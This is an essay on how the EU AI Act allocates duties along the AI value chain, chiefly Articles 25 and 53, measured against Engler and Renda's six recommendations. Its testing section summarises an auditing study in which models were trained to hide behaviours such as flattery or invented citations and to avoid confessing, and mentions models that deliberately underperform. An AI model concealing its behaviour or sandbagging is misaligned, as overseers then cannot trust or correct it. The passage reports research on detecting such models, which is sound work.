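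Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, a blog post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, object to tying duties to the method of release. They want the same requirements for design, quality and reliability whether a company offers an API or a download, so that the law does not distort the market. Their objection counts against recommendations 1 and 4 together. Engler and Renda had warned that developers would choose whatever form of sale exposed them least, and a complete exemption for open-source release gives developers another option.

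But equal duties are hard to apply to models that have left their developer's control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds that many possible upstream obligations would be impractical for open models, and that even developers of closed models are unlikely to manage every risky change their customers make. These findings support Engler and Renda's doubts about the French draft, but they don't justify excusing developers from responsibility for the risks they can manage.

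### Does holding the model allow better testing?

Recommendation 1 and Engler's article both rely on the claim that a company can test a model far better if it holds the model object. Charnock and colleagues broadly agree. They distinguish "black-box" access, which only lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, from "white-box" access, which also lets the tester examine and alter the model's internal workings. They conclude from earlier research that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, because a tester can never try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators still have only black-box access.

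However, a developer can provide white-box access without transferring the model. It can offer many of the same tools through a special API while keeping the model on its own servers, or let testers work on its premises. Engler and Renda compared the model object with the commercial APIs of 2022 and overlooked this option, which would give an HR firm's auditor much of what they wanted. Short testing periods and a lack of information can also limit evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stress that evaluators often receive little information.

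Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the claim more directly. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, and lowered it slightly on those with the most effective training against confessing.

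Holding the model therefore helps less with finding faults than Engler and Renda assumed, though it makes a real difference in repairing them. The experiment has limits because an AI agent may use internal tools badly, and Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Their best tools also need features that a commercial API may not offer, such as letting the tester write the start of the model's answer. But an HR firm is mostly looking for simpler problems than a hidden loyalty, and Karvonen and Marks found bias in leading commercial models without holding any of them.

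The argument from cost is also weaker than it looks, because although an API customer pays for each test, a company that holds a large model has to pay for the hardware to run it. Küspert and colleagues point out that this expense can prevent a company from modifying or even loading a model.

### How general the models turned out to be

Engler and Renda disliked the term "general-purpose" and preferred "multi-task" or "multi-purpose". They noted that Gato, one of the broadest models of 2022, could perform 604 tasks, and that Google's language model PaLM was "entirely unable" to recommend films. Engler's article calls such models "merely multi-purpose". That description fit some systems at the time but is now outdated. Chatbots recommend films on request, and Teichmann describes models that companies can adapt for uses ranging from writing code to giving medical advice. The investigator in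 the AuditBench experiment was a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and a set of tools.

The narrow description was also in tension with recommendation 2, which depends on there being too many uses for a developer to foresee. The two are compatible if a model has few tasks but many applications. Summarising text, for example, is one task that serves lawyers, doctors and recruiters. A developer could then list what it trained the model to do and leave the applications to others, which is roughly what the option of stating foreseen uses requires. The civil society letter already defined general-purpose systems more broadly, to include those that can do things nobody specifically trained them to do.

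As models have come closer to that definition, Engler and Renda's case against assessing every use in advance has become stronger, but their proposed list of foreseen uses has become less helpful. An employer that asked for the list today might read that the model is good at writing and analysis, and would still have to find out for itself whether the model ranks nurses fairly.

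## What the AI Act adopted, rejected and later changed

The Council's position of 6 December 2022, the first official one after the report, went against it. Under this position, a general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, much as in the French draft that Engler and Renda had criticised. The main concession was that the Commission would first adapt the requirements to such systems, considering what was technically feasible and how the value chain worked.

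The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known. It wanted separate rules for "foundation models", its name for broadly trained models that suit many tasks. Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, vet training data, test the models and write instructions for downstream companies. Parliament also proposed written agreements between high-risk providers and their suppliers, and protection for small firms against unfair terms in those agreements. The final Act kept the written agreements, in Article 25, but dropped the protection for small firms.

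In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This proposal was closer to recommendation 2 than anything the Council or Parliament had adopted, but it failed. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a note on the Act's history, describes the institutions' disagreements on matters ranging from the Act's scope to its enforcement. The institutions reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act became law the following June.

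### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The 2024 Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This information includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of what it trained the model on.

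Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

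The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, which do not include bias in hiring: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

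The AI Act's chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the article on fines for model developers did not apply from that date. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose those fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

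### The six recommendations compared with the law

| Recommendation | Outcome | What the law does | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk uses | Mostly rejected | Does not discourage APIs, but makes developers share information and agree on assistance | 25(4), 53(1)(b) |
| 2. Use soft commitments for model developers | Partly adopted | Creates a voluntary code, but as a way to meet binding duties | 53, 55, 56 |
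| 3. Discourage software with AI code for high-risk uses | Rejected | Contains no warning or special rule | None |
| 4. Exempt the release of open-source models | Partly adopted | Exempts some systems, components and paperwork, with large exceptions | 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) |
| 5. Clarify who is the high-risk provider in common arrangements | Partly adopted | Clarifies rebranding, changes of purpose and modification; requires guidelines | 25, 96(1)(a) |
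| 6. Add duties for users | Largely adopted | Requires competent oversight and notice to affected people | 26(2), 26(11) |

Engler and Renda offered two ways to carry out their first recommendation. The law now includes a version of one, mandatory collaboration, but has no counterpart to the other, encouraging developers to transfer the model object. The Act treats an API as an ordinary way to supply a model. One recital lists APIs alongside downloads and physical copies, and Article 53 applies to models supplied in any of these ways.

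The outcome for recommendation 2 is better than what Engler and Renda proposed. A code can be revised as models change, and the binding duties still apply to a company that dislikes the code. The amending regulation of 2026 states that these codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. The Act also adopted the option of requiring developers to state the tasks they had in mind. But it does not require a conformity assessment of the model for every foreseeable use, the requirement in the French draft that Engler and Renda most objected to.

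The gap that Engler and Renda found for software with AI code remains. Parliament's 2023 position would have let a vendor without access to the buyer's data make the buyer responsible for that data by contract, but the final Act does not include that clause. The Act requires deployers to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and "sufficiently representative". But input data means the data from which a system produces an output, so an employer's old hiring records used for training do not clearly qualify.

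The Act's open-source exemptions are much narrower than recommendation 4, which would have let a developer release a file and explain nothing. The Act does not allow this. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source *systems* unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. For general-purpose *models*, Article 53(2) removes only the two documentation duties. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and a model with systemic risk gets no exemption. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public.

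The Act adopted more of Recommendation 5's principles than its examples. It contains no list of business models and does not say who is normally the provider when a contractor builds a system to order. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, and the 2026 amendment extended this duty to Article 26, which covers deployers.

On recommendation 6, Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a system with a listed high-risk use makes or helps make decisions about them. The 2026 amendment left the stricter oversight rule unchanged but softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

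### Article 25 after the 2026 amendment

Article 25 replaced Article 28 of the Commission's draft. Lawmakers later amended Article 25 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union), adopted on 8 July 2026. Much of the Omnibus simplifies or postpones the Act, but its changes to Article 25 mostly strengthen that article.

As under Article 28 of the draft, a company can become a high-risk provider through rebranding, substantial modification or a change of purpose. The adopted rule on changes of purpose closes the draft's loophole by covering systems that were not high-risk before, expressly including general-purpose ones. The initial provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which settles Engler and Renda's doubt about whether one customer's alteration could free the vendor from responsibility for every copy.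 This also applies to rebranding, so the vendor and the company that rebrands its software no longer both count as providers of the rebranded version.

All of this was in the 2024 Act, as was a general duty on the initial provider to cooperate with the new one. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a Commission website, marks every part of the second paragraph as amended, which makes the change look larger than it was. The new part is a list of what the initial provider must supply where relevant:

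- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new provider's obligations have been met;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If an employer substantially modifies a vendor's applicant-ranking tool, the vendor can therefore no longer satisfy its duty with marketing material. It would have to disclose, for example, that the tool is known to misread foreign qualifications. "Targeted" access need not mean handing over the model, so the law is closer to the controlled testing access that Engler and Renda overlooked than to the transfer Engler wanted.

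The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". In the 2024 text, this opt-out released the vendor from handing over documentation, and the amended text also releases it from cooperating. Unlike the French draft, Article 25 does not require the vendor to act in good faith or to have no reason to expect misuse. A vendor could put the sentence in its terms and continue to sell to recruitment agencies until someone objected. This is a serious weakness because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to opt out.

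The second paragraph does not apply to a company merely because it supplied a model. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a negotiating table dated 8 May 2026, sets out the institutions' positions next to the draft deal. Parliament would have imposed the duty to cooperate on developers whose general-purpose models ended up in high-risk systems. The draft deal dropped that wording and instead added "AI model" to the fourth paragraph, which covers suppliers.

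That paragraph requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Adding "AI model" probably confirmed the existing rule more than it extended it, because Schnurr had already counted models as components before the amendment became law. The second paragraph gives the new provider a minimum list, while the fourth leaves the contents of the agreement to negotiation, which favours a large model developer over a small HR firm. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

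During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that breaches would also become punishable. The final text does this by adding the second and fourth paragraphs of Article 25 to the list of provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list previously omitted them, so any penalty depended on each member state's rules. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized firms and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000, and a large developer with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million.

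These duties do not apply yet. Article 25 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, with these dates as the latest possible, but the European Parliament (2026) asked for fixed dates, and the final text has them.

### A ranking tool built on another company's model

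Suppose an HR software firm uses a general-purpose model through an API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and first sells it in January 2028. Ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use, and the firm sells the tool under its own name, so the firm is the high-risk provider under the ordinary definition. It has all of a provider's duties, from the conformity assessment to monitoring after sale. The employers who buy the tool are deployers, with the oversight and notice duties in Article 26.

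The model's developer already has to give the HR firm the information that Article 53 requires. From December 2027 the two must also have a written agreement. The firm might use the agreement to obtain test results for CVs in different languages, or advance notice when the developer replaces the model. But the developer does not have to accept the HR firm as a customer or test whether the model ranks nurses fairly.

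The result would change if the firm took a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, and repurposed it to rank applicants. The chatbot's provider would then be an initial provider and would have to hand over documentation, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses.

The high-risk requirements also depend on when a tool was first sold. If the firm had first sold its tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version without meeting them until it significantly changed the design. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even when a tool needs improving.

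Fine-tuning may also make the HR firm the provider of a *model*, with duties under Article 53. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, warned of "scope creep" towards companies further down the chain. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models greatly reduced that risk. They suggest that a company becomes a model provider if modifying the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train it.

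A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The threshold is therefore 2.4 × 10²³. If the HR firm fine-tunes the whole model once on 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. It would need five billion applications of that length to reach the threshold.

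If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The HR firm would still be far below either. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used for a modification rather than its effect, so a small amount of fine-tuning could make a model much less fair to applicants without making the company that did it a new model provider. The HR firm would still be responsible for the ranking tool, so this gap matters less than it would if the firm released the model for others to use.

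### What Article 25 leaves unclear

Article 53(2) can excuse developers of open-source general-purpose models from giving documentation to downstream companies. But Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers, exempts only open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, this means a developer that has put a model online for anyone to download needs a written agreement with every company that uses it in a high-risk system, though it may not know who those companies are. One could treat the open-source licence as the agreement, but a standard licence contains little about testing or technical assistance.

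The clause on suppliers also does not specify how far up the chain it applies. An HR firm that builds on Microsoft's Copilot can ask Microsoft for an agreement, but it is unclear whether OpenAI, whose model Copilot uses, must sign one too. Schnurr warns that too broad a duty could turn high-risk obligations into general requirements for anyone who supplies AI components, and lead some to stop supplying high-risk providers. He recommends guidance based on principles and tested on concrete cases. That seems sensible, though an HR firm with no bargaining power would also need fairly firm minimum requirements for suppliers.

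The opt-out also has a drafting problem. It provides that "this paragraph" shall not apply, but the same paragraph contains the rule that the initial provider stops being the provider. Under a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk use would remain a provider of a system that a customer changed against its wishes. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, because the rest of the sentence concerns only cooperation and documentation, but they kept the wording when they amended the paragraph.

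The Act also leaves room for dispute over how much a model developer may withhold as a trade secret. Article 25 protects trade secrets in connection with its second and third paragraphs but does not mention the fourth, where a developer is most likely to invoke them. A recital supports protection under the fourth paragraph too.

The Act also does not settle who would enforce the supplier's side of an agreement. The new fines apply to "providers and operators". A model developer is a provider under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, but a company that only labels data or runs a search service may be neither. National authorities would normally supervise the HR firm's tool, while the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. Article 25 is in the high-risk chapter, which suggests that a national authority could act against the model's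 developer.

### How much the report influenced the law

Most parts of the report that became law came from other sources. Recommendation 4 praised an open-source exemption that Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed, and recommendation 6 endorsed duties in the draft report by Benifei and Tudorache. The French draft already required model developers to cooperate with downstream companies. Engler and Renda modelled their voluntary code on one that the Commission's draft proposed for systems that were not high-risk. Nothing in the Act reflects the two proposals most clearly Engler and Renda's own, which were to discourage API access and to discourage software with AI code.

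The report seems more likely to have influenced the 2026 changes, because they deal with exactly the information that it wanted downstream companies to have. But according to the negotiating table, the new list in Article 25 came from Parliament's position, and the amending regulation's recitals neither cite the report nor explain the change. EU regulations rarely credit think tanks, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence against influence. Renda's earlier work for the Commission makes it plausible that officials read the report, but it does not show that they acted on it.

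There is better evidence that the report influenced later analysis than that it influenced the Act. Schnurr cites it for the point that real value chains are more complex than the roles in the Act, and CEPS's page lists 6,422 downloads. Showing influence on the Act would require a legislative document that cites the report or an account from one of the negotiators.
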